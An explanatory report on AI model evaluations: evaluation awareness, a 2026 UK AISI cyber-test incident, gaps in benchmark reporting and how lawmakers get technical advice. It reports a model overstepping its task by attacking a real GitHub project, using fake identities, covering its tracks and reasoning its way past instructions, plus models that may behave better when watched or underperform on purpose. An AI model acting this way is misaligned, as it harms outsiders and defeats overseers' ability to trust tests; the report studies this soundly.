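Researchers call a model's ability to tell tests from ordinary use evaluation awareness. It can appear early in training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models whose weights (the numbers that training produces) are public. Given one test prompt and one ordinary prompt, the best simple statistical measure of each model's activity could identify the test more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

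The researchers could also examine versions of the Olmo models saved at different stages of training. The signal was already present in the base model, before its developers trained it to act as an assistant, and grew stronger when they trained it on examples of good answers. Developers therefore could not remove evaluation awareness just by leaving out safety training. The signal may also be present when nothing in a model's output reveals it, so testers who read only the output can miss it.

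In 2025, two leading models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, could tell test scenarios from real deployment when researchers asked them to, although Opus 4.5 brought up the subject less often unprompted. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*, which covers tests of these models, describes finding out whether a model will misbehave as significantly harder than finding out what it can do.

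A model's awareness that it is being tested can distort the result in either direction. The model may behave better than it would in real use, which makes the result too favourable. If it treats the people in the test as fictional, it may instead behave worse than it would towards real people, which makes the result too alarming. In a test of dangerous abilities, a model could in principle also do badly on purpose, and testers would then wrongly conclude that it lacks those abilities.

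### The UK test of July 2026

An accident at UK AISI showed why "it thought it was only a test" is a poor excuse for a model's behavior. The institute was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to find a protected piece of data. It tested seven models over 122 runs in total. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the testers deliberately gave the models internet access, because a human attacker would have it, and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

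In 10 runs, models took actions against real people or organisations outside the test. UK AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 took part in 43 runs and was responsible for nine of the 10 in which these actions occurred, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review software. It created fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

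The institute accepted part of the blame. Nobody had told the models to avoid real people, and a mistake in some of the instructions made the task look impossible within the rules. That does not fully explain what happened, since Mythos 5 also went outside the task's limits in some runs where it had everything it needed. The testers had given it internet access, so it did not escape from a sealed environment.

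#### Replaying the attack

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) investigates why the model had done it. The researchers took the record of the run up to the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit its code, condensed it into the kind of summary that models use to keep track of long tasks, and let the model continue. A simulator with no internet access supplied the responses, so nothing reached the real world. The researchers then added as many as 16 pieces of information to the summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test and that the model was working on the real internet.

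With all 16 additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run. Yet when the researchers asked it about an attack separately, it usually answered that attacking would harm a real person and fell outside its task. They then added a section to the summary that said "DO NOT ATTACK", and it still continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs. A questionnaire would have given a much more favourable picture of Mythos 5 than observing its behaviour during the task.

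The model often argued, on poor evidence, that the maintainer was part of the exercise. For example, it pointed to a file in the project with instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers have such files. All the invalid arguments the researchers found favoured continuing the attack. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewards models for reaching conclusions that let them finish the job. They say their evidence for this cause is indirect, because they do not know enough about how Anthropic trained the model.

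#### Why newer models did better

To see whether the behaviour was a one-off, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated cyber challenges and ran eight models through each several times. They counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. When a model stopped short of that, they read its written reasoning to see why.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping |
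|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

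Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or outside its task, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would not work. GPT-5.5 might therefore attack more often where attacking is easier. The figure for Opus 4.8 may also be too low, because in 153 of its 200 runs it ran out of space for text before the test was due to end.

The rule for zero failures applies here too. If Opus 5.5's 300 runs were independent, they would be consistent with a true rate of up to 1%. But the test ran each of 100 scenarios three times. If repeating a scenario adds almost no new information, the test amounts to about 100 trials and the limit is closer to 3%. For GPT-5.5, the same reasoning gives a limit between 0.6% and 3%. Mythos 5.1's single attempt in 300 runs does not show that it is worse than Opus 5.5.

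The drop from 60% for Mythos 5 to 1% or less for later Anthropic models is far too large to be chance, but it may not mean that the later models behave better. Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2% of runs that it might be in a test of its conduct, and it identified that purpose 45% of the time when the researchers asked afterwards. The later Anthropic models did both much more often. The institute therefore could not tell how much of the improvement came from better behaviour and how much from recognising the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about this.

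GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret for another reason. In 89% of runs it stated that its tools' responses were fabricated, which they were. The 32% figure might be lower if the model believed that real people were at risk. But models sometimes mistake real situations for fake ones. Mythos 5 did so in July, and OpenAI has reported that 0.76% of its internal use contained signs that a model thought it was in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says that nothing is real.

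#### The hazards of testing

These percentages do not predict how often ordinary users will encounter the behaviour. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is elsewhere, though the attack on the GitHub project did happen.

The attack made the test itself a danger to outsiders. The institute had no system for watching the runs live, and its security team noticed the problem only because data was leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff shut down the runs within an hour of declaring an incident, but the unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier. They later searched about 40,000 older test records for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

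Anthropic has described four other incidents, all in tests that the same outside partner built. The testers told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic found that its monitoring system would probably not have raised an alarm in one incident, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look legitimate.

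The UK institute now requires its staff to justify internet access for each test and is building live monitoring. A closed network protects outsiders, but it removes routes that a real attacker could use, and their absence may help a model detect that it is being tested. Lawmakers who require realistic tests of dangerous abilities are also asking somebody to run a dangerous system, so they need to provide a way to contain it.

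### Tests of safeguards

If testers get past a model's safeguard, they have proved that it can fail, but if they don't, they have shown only that they could not find a way through with the skills, time and access they had. The number of weaknesses they report is therefore a minimum, and attackers may keep looking for years after the testers have finished.

A safeguard may also work well at first and fail after someone changes the model. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute reported on one safeguard for biological models with public weights, removing hazardous material from the training data. It found the method effective and selective in what it blocked, but not necessarily durable if someone trains the model further, which anyone with the skill and equipment can do when the weights are public. A successful test of the safeguard therefore applies only to the version of the model that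 was tested.

### What a test can support

Officials can rely on a test most when it proves that a model has a dangerous ability. If a model has completed an attack without cheating, it is capable of that attack, however artificial the other parts of the test were. It is still unclear how often the model would succeed, and against what defences.

Tests are also good for comparing versions of a model if the testers keep the conditions the same. To compare abilities, testers need to give each version the same tools and enough computing power to show what it can do. Comparing behaviour also requires versions that are about equally likely to recognise the test, which the later Anthropic models and Mythos 5 were not.

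A model's failure at a dangerous task can support a claim of safety, but testers first have to define what level of ability would be dangerous. They then have to try hard to get the model to reach that level, find that it falls far short, and check that more time, tools or computing no longer improve its performance. The conclusion that the model is not yet capable can then form part of a safety case, which AISI defines as a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular training or deployment context.

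A claim that a model falls "far short" of the danger level requires a large margin. Giving leading models more tokens, with no other change, multiplied their estimated time horizon by seven. So a model tested with a low token limit may already have reached the danger level even if it appears to fall short by a factor of two.

Supporters of this approach can argue that it is enough for now, at least for dangers well beyond a model's abilities. A model that cannot carry out an attack is safe in that respect, whatever its goals and however weak its safeguards. Officials then don't have to determine whether it behaves well only when it is being watched. They can also test the next version before its release and withdraw the assurance if that version is no longer well short of being able to carry out the attack.

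One objection to relying on a safety margin is that it shrinks as models improve, sometimes faster than officials can respond. In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that the cyber time horizon, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete, was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Both models also saturated some of the institute's cyber tests, scoring near 100%. On Cooling Tower, the institute's industrial-control simulation, a cautious finding of "not yet" held for only about a month before a newer version of Mythos completed the simulation.

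Developers can largely no longer argue that the leading models are incapable of cyberattacks. That argument can still hold for weaker models, and for dangers where a model falls well short of the harmful level even when testers try hard to draw out its abilities. Once a model is capable of the harm, its developer has to argue that the safeguards will hold or that the model will not choose to cause it. Both arguments rest on weaker evidence, and the second is especially hard to establish when the model recognises that it is being tested.

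## How results are reported and what is left out

Testers usually know whether a model failed a test for a dangerous capability because it lacked that capability or because it ran out of tokens. Lawmakers and their staff have only the written report, and if it doesn't give the token limit, they cannot tell which.

To judge a result, a reader needs to know six things:

- *Which version of the model the testers used.* Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two names refer to one underlying model. Fable, which anyone can use, has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. A hacking score for Mythos therefore does not show what an ordinary customer could get Fable to do.
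- *The setup*, including the format of the questions, the instructions, the tools and the scoring rule.
- *The elicitation effort.* Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives the effort setting in its title, and reports that the model took 44 minutes and cost $26.54 per task.
- *A baseline*, such as the score of human experts or an earlier model on the same questions.
- *The uncertainty*, usually given as a margin of error.
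- *Who ran the test*, and whether they had a stake in the result.

### What one system card left out

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) turned requirements like these into a 28-item checklist for reports on chemical and biological benchmarks. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Some items are alternatives, such as the separate questions for human and automatic grading, so at most 23 apply to any one test.

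Three of STREAM's creators then used it to grade the reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published with their leading models in spring 2025. Their paper, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025), describes how OpenAI's o3 report presented the Virology Capabilities Test. The benchmark, made by the biosecurity group SecureBio, tests whether models can identify what went wrong in a laboratory procedure.

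| What a reader needs | OpenAI's report on o3 and the virology test |
|---|---|
| Format of the questions | Given: the model chooses one answer |
| Score of an earlier model | Given |
| Score of human experts | Given |
| Margin of error | Missing |
| Sample question | Missing |
| Full account of the elicitation | Missing |
| Effect of the format on the result | Missing |
| Findings that would have changed the conclusion | Missing |

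The last two omissions matter most. Both o3 and its predecessor, o1, scored 59%, so a reader would conclude that o3 was no better at this kind of work. SecureBio later tested both models with a harder format, which required picking every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Scores on the easier format had probably saturated. SecureBio published its recommendation to use the harder format only after OpenAI's report came out, so OpenAI could not have followed that advice, but it could have warned readers that the easier format might hide a difference.

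Elsewhere in the same report, OpenAI did clearly explain that it had changed ProtocolQA, another laboratory benchmark, from multiple choice to open-ended questions. Its account of ProtocolQA met 11 of the 20 applicable STREAM items at least in part, while its account of a set of long-form questions on biological risk met only 8 of 22.

The other two reports had different gaps. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with older Gemini models, which showed that it had improved but not whether the improvement was worrying. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. They note that this comparison is flawed because the experts had answered a harder format of the virology test than the model had. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 gave no examples from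 a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons, so an outsider could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a procedure.

Across the three reports, 16 of the 23 items were met, fully or partly, by at least one developer, so a developer could fix many of its gaps by copying its competitors. No developer gave a sample question or a full account of its elicitation, or said what findings would have proved its conclusion wrong.

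Reed and colleagues had to use their own judgement when grading, though they let the companies comment on the grades. They also chose companies that were already among the most open. Some other companies had published no report on their leading model, or too little about these tests to grade.

### Longer reports, and later corrections

System cards have become long. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, by a regular reviewer of these cards, puts the one for those models at more than 200 pages. Few legislative aides will read the whole card, and most will rely on the summary at the front.

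Even a good, detailed summary can be misread. In its summary for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic names METR as an outside tester whose findings agreed with its own assessment. It also raises its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", and explains that recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. But the summary's comparison with Claude Opus 5 on hacking tests is for Mythos 5.1, and an aide who skips the explanation of the names may think it describes the public product.

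Developers also revise the cards after publishing them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 came out on 9 June. Two days later the company corrected several figures that had the name Mythos instead of Fable. It also corrected the effort setting at which Fable 5 had done best on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, from "max" to "high". Even a careful reader of the first version could have got both the model and the setup wrong.

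The tests can change too. On 22 September, OpenAI (2026) noted in its card for GPT-6 Astra that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations, and it added the model's results on the new versions in an appendix. Publishing a list of changes, as both companies do, is good practice, but it helps only readers who go back to the card. If a senator has already quoted a figure in a letter, the figure in the letter does not change.

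### An audit of the public record

Reed and colleagues examined three documents on one kind of risk. In *Evaluation Cards*, a much larger study, Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026) reviewed published advice on how to evaluate AI. They screened 748 papers, kept 52 from 2020 to 2025, and extracted 730 recommendations. They used these to work out what information should accompany a result, including the purpose of the test and the terms on which others can repeat it.

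They then built a website that combines existing databases of test results and benchmark descriptions and shows readers what is missing from each record. In June 2026 it covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results from 30 organisations. The audit of this collection produced three percentages that are easy to misread.

The first is that 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For ordinary benchmarks, the researchers looked for only two settings: the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary, and the maximum number of tokens. Changing the token limit alone can change a result greatly, as it did in the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests, so a record that omits it can be almost impossible to interpret. For tests of agents, which carry out tasks with tools, the researchers also looked for the plan of the test and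 the limits on it, but found neither in any record.

In 180 cases where a developer and an outside tester both reported a model's result on the same benchmark, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outside testers' records contained 16.6% of them on average.

These figures come from a database, which may be missing settings that developers have published but nobody has transcribed. The same problem affects the audit's finding that the median benchmark had only 10.7% of the recommended documentation (three of 28 items). Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching description in the database. Among the benchmarks reported for GPT-5, documentation was 93% complete for those with a description and 11% complete for the others. The low median therefore mostly reflects the many benchmarks without a description, and is weak evidence of how well their makers documented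 them.

For 98.2% of pairs of a model and a benchmark, only one party had reported a result. That party was often not the model's developer. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, 95.5% of the 401 models had results only from third parties. Developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on agent benchmarks and 0.8% on safety benchmarks. A politician could easily misread the 98.2% figure as the share of cases in which only the AI company reported results for its own model.

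The collection also includes thousands of models that few people have reason to test. GPT-5 had 213 results from 19 organisations, and only 27 came from its developer. The 98.2% figure still shows that readers can rarely check one report against another.

When reports can be compared, they often disagree. In 94 of the 181 groups of results reported by several organisations (51.9%), the scores differed by more than 5% of the scale, or five points on a test marked out of 100. Three organisations' scores for GPT-5 on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. Depending on the figure chosen, someone could describe the model as good at the test or as nearly perfect.

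Some of the disagreements may not be real. Organisations use different names for the same benchmark, so Ghosh and colleagues matched the names with software, which got 77.4% of benchmarks right in a check of 200. They acknowledge that some comparisons may be between different tests. In one of their examples, Llama 3.2 scored 20.9% on MMLU-Pro according to one organisation and 61.8% according to another. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so the two scores may be for different models. The 5% threshold also doesn't account for chance variation. The audit is good evidence that public records contain too little detail to explain why scores differ, but 181 groups are too few, and too uncertain, to establish that half of all AI test results are unreliable.

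### What policy readers asked for

Ghosh and colleagues also interviewed people who work with test results, between February and April 2026. They give the number as 10 in some places and 12 in others, and they list 12 participants. They classed five of the participants as policy people: two who run evaluations at a North American government agency, the head of an evaluation team at a European one, the head of policy at a non-profit, and a policy assistant in the EU. Three of the five were also technical specialists, so the interviews are better evidence about expert officials than about legislators.

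All five participants said policymakers need clear conclusions, because policymakers have little time to piece together the technical details. All five also wanted to know who had reported a result, especially whether it was the developer. It was mainly the policy participants who asked whether a score was documented well enough to interpret it for a decision. The technical participants cared more about exact settings and scoring methods.

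The researchers responded by giving the website two views of each record. The technical view lists the missing settings. The summary view replaces the list with a sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented", and explains in plain words what the benchmark measures, its main weakness and its intended use. One policy participant called the time this saved "huge". That is encouraging but weak evidence, because the researchers recruited the participants through their own networks and were showing them their own tool. They have not yet systematically tested whether the tool helps people interpret results correctly.

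Simpler wording also solves only part of the problem, because a summary page or plain-language briefing cannot include details that nobody recorded, such as an evaluation's token limit.

### Who uses the scores

Companies publish benchmark scores prominently, but the people who make decisions about models often want other information. For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in the United States in September 2024: eight in research, eight who built, used or invested in AI products, and three in policy. All of them used benchmarks to compare models, but they differed over what they could conclude from a better score.

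For researchers, a better score was usually enough. One said that a paper whose method does not beat the benchmark won't get published. People in product and policy had to decide whether a model was good enough for a particular use, which they could not judge by comparing it with another model. A bad score, which one engineer called a "hammer blow", could end a project, but a good score was rarely decisive. One software developer had never seen anyone decide whether to launch a product based on a benchmark.

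One participant gave the example of a legal benchmark on which every model scores between 70% and 80%. A law firm cannot tell from those scores whether to use any of the models. If human lawyers score 60%, the models are doing very well, but the firm might still want 95% before it relies on one. Another participant compared a benchmark score to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but poor for comparing two people's health.

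Lawmakers usually need to know what a model can do, which is a harder question than how it ranks against other models. A rule that applies above a danger threshold, for example, depends on the model's abilities, and its rank does not establish those. One of the policy participants, a research scientist, made the same point to Hardy and colleagues. The study included only three people from policy, none of them a legislator, so it cannot show how lawmakers use scores. Models have improved enormously since 2024, but buyers and officials still can't tell from a higher score whether it is high enough.

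People who make benchmarks know little about who uses them. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks, four in industry and one at a university, whose work covered subjects such as bias, toxic language and mental health. One had put a benchmark on Hugging Face, a site where people share models and data, and presented it at a conference, but never found out whether any company had adopted it. He had planned to keep it up to date but lost the incentive. One of the five regularly updated a benchmark, but the other four had not changed theirs since publication and did not intend to.

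The industry participants checked the safety of their own companies' products with internal tests rather than published benchmarks. They said these tests draw on red-teaming, usage records, and user feedback. Companies change the tests continually and rarely show them to outsiders. One participant thought that companies often publish safety benchmarks as part of a public relations campaign, and another worried that such benchmarks give developers a false sense of safety.

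The study interviewed only five people, recruited mainly through the researchers' contacts and social media, so it cannot show how common any of this is. But their accounts agree with those in the 2024 study, where several participants had also built private tests because the public ones did not fit their products. A company may therefore publish one set of results and base its release decision on another. Officials who ask only for benchmark scores may never see the evidence behind that decision.

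### The limits of a checklist

Medical researchers had a similar problem with incomplete reports and drew up CONSORT, a standard list of what a clinical trial report should contain. McCaslin and colleagues offer it as an example for AI to follow. They argue that a standard would also save developers work, because staff often write model reports under intense time pressure and have to decide each time what to include.

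Ghosh and colleagues are less hopeful about forms that somebody has to fill in. Developers have not widely adopted earlier forms, which duplicate work they already do for system cards. The website from Ghosh and colleagues collects information that is already public and shows what is missing. This requires no work from developers but gives them only a mild incentive to publish more. The two approaches complement each other fairly well, since the website can include only information that somebody has written down.

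Neither approach measures whether a test is good. A developer could describe a badly designed benchmark completely and get full marks. Ghosh and colleagues expect some companies to present a high completeness score as proof of a rigorous evaluation, so their website awards no grades. A full description is still useful because it lets a specialist see when a test is bad.

Selective reporting is harder to catch, because readers can't tell that a test was left out if nobody mentioned it. McCaslin and colleagues cite research that found companies had tried several variants of a model to do well on a particular benchmark, or had compared their models with competitors' outdated scores. A company can also report only the results it got with safeguards switched on. STREAM asks developers to state what result would disprove their conclusion, and whether they committed to that criterion before running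 the test. This would make it harder to move the threshold afterwards, but it is one of the items that none of the three developers met in 2025.

### What developers have reason to withhold

Some secrecy keeps a test valid. One benchmark developer told Li and colleagues that a question is valid only until its author shares it, because AI companies will collect it as training data. He now estimates an expiry date for each set of questions he publishes. Secrecy can also protect the public, since a detailed account of a test about biological weapons might help someone make such a weapon. And a company may not want its competitors to learn how it tests its products.

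McCaslin and colleagues propose that developers leave dangerous details out of the public report but show them to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and print a statement from that third party in the report. For private benchmarks, Reed and colleagues suggest publishing a single sample question, with parts blacked out if necessary. This would show readers what kind of task the model faced while keeping the rest of the questions private.

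STREAM lets developers withhold details when they reasonably believe publishing them would be against the public interest. This exception fits trade secrets less well, because losing a commercial advantage is a different kind of harm. Li and colleagues ask companies for less, a general description of how they test for safety. Officials would then at least know what evidence exists.

Developers could safely publish much of what they leave out. Margins of error and the number of times a test was run would not help anyone build a weapon, and the human baseline is often already in the benchmark's published paper. Elicitation, the methods testers use to draw out a model's abilities, is harder to disclose. A full account could help an attacker draw out a dangerous ability, but without it a reader cannot tell whether a model failed a test because it lacks the ability or because the testers did not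 draw it out.

A third party's statement is therefore most valuable when it covers elicitation, if readers trust whoever signs it. Readers can judge a government institute partly by the test reports it publishes, but in the United States, CAISI has stopped publishing them.

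## What lawmakers know, who informs them and with what interests

Many writers on AI policy assume that lawmakers understand little about AI tests. DeFranco and Biersmith (2024) state in *Assessing the State of AI Policy* that most policymakers lack the technical knowledge to judge whether a new AI technology is safe and effective. They may well be right, but no published study appears to have shown legislators an AI evaluation result and checked what they concluded from it.

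*Regulating AI* (2026), a study of AI policy in US states, used committee reports instead of interviews, partly because legislators are hard to recruit for research. It therefore could not establish what the policymakers personally thought.

### Surveys of opinion and tests of knowledge

Most surveys of policymakers ask about their opinions or their use of AI. In a 2026 survey of 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff by the consultancy Penta Group, 27% said that AI informs their views on a topic, up from 17% a year earlier (Hawkins, 2026, *AI use surges among policymakers*). But someone can use a chatbot every day without knowing how it was tested. A survey that Anthropic published in October 2026 compared the expectations of its staff with those of US adults, but did not sample lawmakers.

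Other surveys measure how well informed officials feel. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 500 local elected officials in 2022 and again in 2023. They found that 52% felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI and 30% felt adequately informed. Representative Don Bacon rated his knowledge five out of ten in an interview with Raasch of Fox News. These answers are a weak measure of knowledge, because people who know little about a subject may not realise what they are missing.

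The nearest thing to a direct test of what lawmakers know concerns statistics. According to Masters in *Behind the numbers*, the Royal Statistical Society put three questions to 101 British MPs in the winter of 2021–22. Just over half (52%) knew that the chance of getting two heads from two tosses of a fair coin is 25%. Because the sample was small, the true share among all MPs could be anywhere from 41% to 61%. The MPs did better than the public, of whom only one in four got the same question right, according to the Royal Statistical Society's *Heads or tails?* (2022).

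Another question is closer to the problem of interpreting an AI evaluation. The MPs had to imagine that they had tested positive for a virus, using a test that gives a false positive to one uninfected person in 1,000, and give the probability that they had the virus. Only 16% correctly answered that they did not have enough information to know. The answer depends partly on how common the virus is. If the test catches every infection, a positive result is right about 99% of the time when one person in ten is infected, but only about 9% of the time when one person in 10,000 is infected. Similarly, an official who hears that a model failed a test for a dangerous ability needs to ask for the token limit if it was not given.

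*Can Politicians Discriminate Between Good and Bad Evidence?* reports three experiments with 3,500 mayors and councillors in six Western democracies. They correctly gave less weight to unrepresentative samples, imprecise estimates and mere correlations, but most still treated unreliable evidence as informative. When the reported effect was large, weak evidence persuaded them as much as strong evidence. If legislators read AI results in the same way, a startling score from a poor test will persuade them as much as one from a good test. However, none of the experiments was about AI, and national legislators usually have more staff than councillors.

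Officials can learn some of these skills quickly. In *Increasing Demand for Evidence in Policymaking*, Pereira and Zelizer randomly assigned local elected officials in Germany, Switzerland and the UK to either a half-day course in evaluating evidence or a placebo course. The training significantly improved officials' statistical literacy and demand for evidence. All the participants had signed up for a course, so the effect might be smaller for officials who would not volunteer.

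Even a well-trained official would find it hard to put together the evidence on AI. Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody maintains a single, up-to-date account of what AI can do, and that researchers have no widely accepted way to classify its abilities. Policymakers therefore have to work from scattered benchmarks and sources.

### Who helps Congress understand technology

Few legislators have time for that work. In 2026, legislators in 48 US states introduced 1,346 bills on AI, about 28 per state, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. South Dakota's state senators have no full-time staff. One of them, Amber Hulse, uses AI to research policy and write legislation, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*.

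Samuel Hammond, who directs AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, sees a shortage of technical talent among congressional staff, especially on the political right. He told Transformer that staff increasingly come to him because their boss wants to "do something on AI" and has given them no other direction.

Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, sees AI as the latest case of a much older problem. Voters choose legislators to represent them, and few legislators are experts in science or technology. In parliamentary systems civil servants develop more of the policy, but the American system leaves Congress to write the laws. Hammond's diagnosis suggests recruiting and training more people, while Kosar's suggests that Congress also needs permanent institutions to deal with the difficult technologies that will follow AI.

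Congress used to have such an institution, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which it created in 1972 to give it independent technical advice. Committee chairs requested studies, and a board of a dozen legislators, balanced between the parties, had to approve them. The office produced about 750 reports in 23 years. By 1995 it had about 200 staff and a budget of $22 million, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Fact Sheet Office of Technology Assessment*. That is about $45 million in today's money.

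Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1995, when Newt Gingrich and other Republicans were trying to shrink the government. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* records the Senate Republican Policy Committee's argument that the Congressional Research Service could probably take over many of the OTA's duties. The argument was reasonable, since Congress had other research bodies, but they did not fully replace the OTA. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, later took up technology assessment. *The Office of Technology Assessment* (Sargent, 2020) reports that the GAO produced only 16 assessments from 2002 to 2019. The OTA produced 750 reports, but these included shorter background papers, so the two totals are not strictly comparable.

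In 2019 the GAO set up a science and technology team with 49 staff, and the team now has more than 100. Kosar calls it "better than nothing" but does not consider it a full replacement for the OTA. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, proposes funding the team to collect research and connect congressional staff with experts. A review that Congress ordered in 2018 also recommended strengthening the existing agencies. But the Congressional Research Service report notes that the reviewers did not evaluate reviving the OTA, so their advice does not show that a larger GAO team would be better than a separate office.

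An aide reading the UK AI Security Institute's report on Claude Mythos Preview could have asked either body what it meant that the simulated network had no active defenders. Staff seem to want this kind of help. In a 2016 survey that the Brennan Center cites, 81% of senior congressional staff called access to good nonpartisan expertise "very important", but 24% were "very satisfied" with what they had.

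Cost is probably not the main obstacle. Zach Graves, a colleague of Hammond's, thinks a modern version of the OTA would cost about $100 million a year, a tiny share of federal spending. Kosar observes that Congress could fund its own agencies at any level it liked, but that voters often think it already has too many staff. The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) argues that a new office will last only if members bring it their questions early and keep coming back. In October 2026, five House members from both parties introduced a bill to create such an office, according to U.S. Representative Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026).

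Germany kept its equivalent of the OTA, which published a study of generative AI for parliament only six months after ChatGPT launched. Britain has put much of its expertise in the executive. The government lets UK AISI exceed the usual civil service pay limits to attract specialists, and brings people from industry into the public sector for a year at a time. UK AISI can test a model itself, whereas a parliamentary study can only assess others' findings. But the institute works for ministers, so legislators who want to question the government's account of a test need advice from someone else. Transformer describes the foreign efforts as a mixed success, and the speed of the German study is not evidence that it improved any law.

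### Fellows, lobbyists and chatbots

Congress also gets outside experts through fellowships. The Horizon Fellowship places technology specialists in Congress and federal agencies, and TechCongress puts technologists in members' offices. Hammond's think tank runs a fellowship for conservatives that trains mid-career staff. The think tank also helps run a network that takes senior policymakers to San Francisco to hear from AI companies.

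Critics say such fellowships are too often linked to the tech industry. A fellow with ties to AI companies might present a test result as the companies would, without meaning to mislead anyone. The best reply is that many of the people who understand AI work in the industry, so banning such ties would leave Congress with fewer people who can recognise a weak test. Kosar thinks industry-funded fellowships do more good than harm, especially if the fellows stay in government, but he asks why Congress does not hire such people itself. Hammond's organisation runs one of these programmes, so he has an interest in the view that Congress needs more training.

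Companies also lobby Congress directly. In 2025 Meta spent $26 million on lobbying and Google $16.5 million, while Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million. The total of $48.5 million is slightly more than the OTA's last budget in today's money, though Meta and Google lobby on many subjects besides AI. A company's briefing can be accurate and still leave out what would hurt the company. Hammond gives the example of Nvidia, which has many chip experts and a commercial interest in the rules on chip sales. Kosar thinks legislators need a broker who can help them understand "what they're not being told".

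Congressional staff now get some of their information from AI companies' products. The House bought 6,000 licences for Microsoft's Copilot in 2025, and one subcommittee has used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and help write the questions. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports no case of a chatbot favouring its maker. But an aide who asks Claude, Anthropic's model, to summarise one of the company's system cards relies on Anthropic for both the report and the interpretation.

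### What developers and evaluators stand to gain

Developers have reasons to advertise high scores and play down risks, but an alarming result can also help them, because a model that can carry out a cyberattack is probably good at other kinds of programming too. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht argues that developers have used moderately frightening results to promote their models. His essay, written when OpenAI's o1 was a recent model, favors evaluations but describes four problems that could weaken political support for them.

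Media coverage and developers' interests both reward dramatic results. According to Leicht, a finding that a model misbehaves in 1% of cases makes almost as good a headline as one of 50%, so evaluators have little reason to measure the rate carefully. But a rare failure can deserve a headline if a single case could do great harm, and some evaluators do publish the rates, as UK AISI did after its July 2026 incident. A result can also be true even if it serves a developer's interests. Mythos Preview, for example, did complete the institute's simulated attack.

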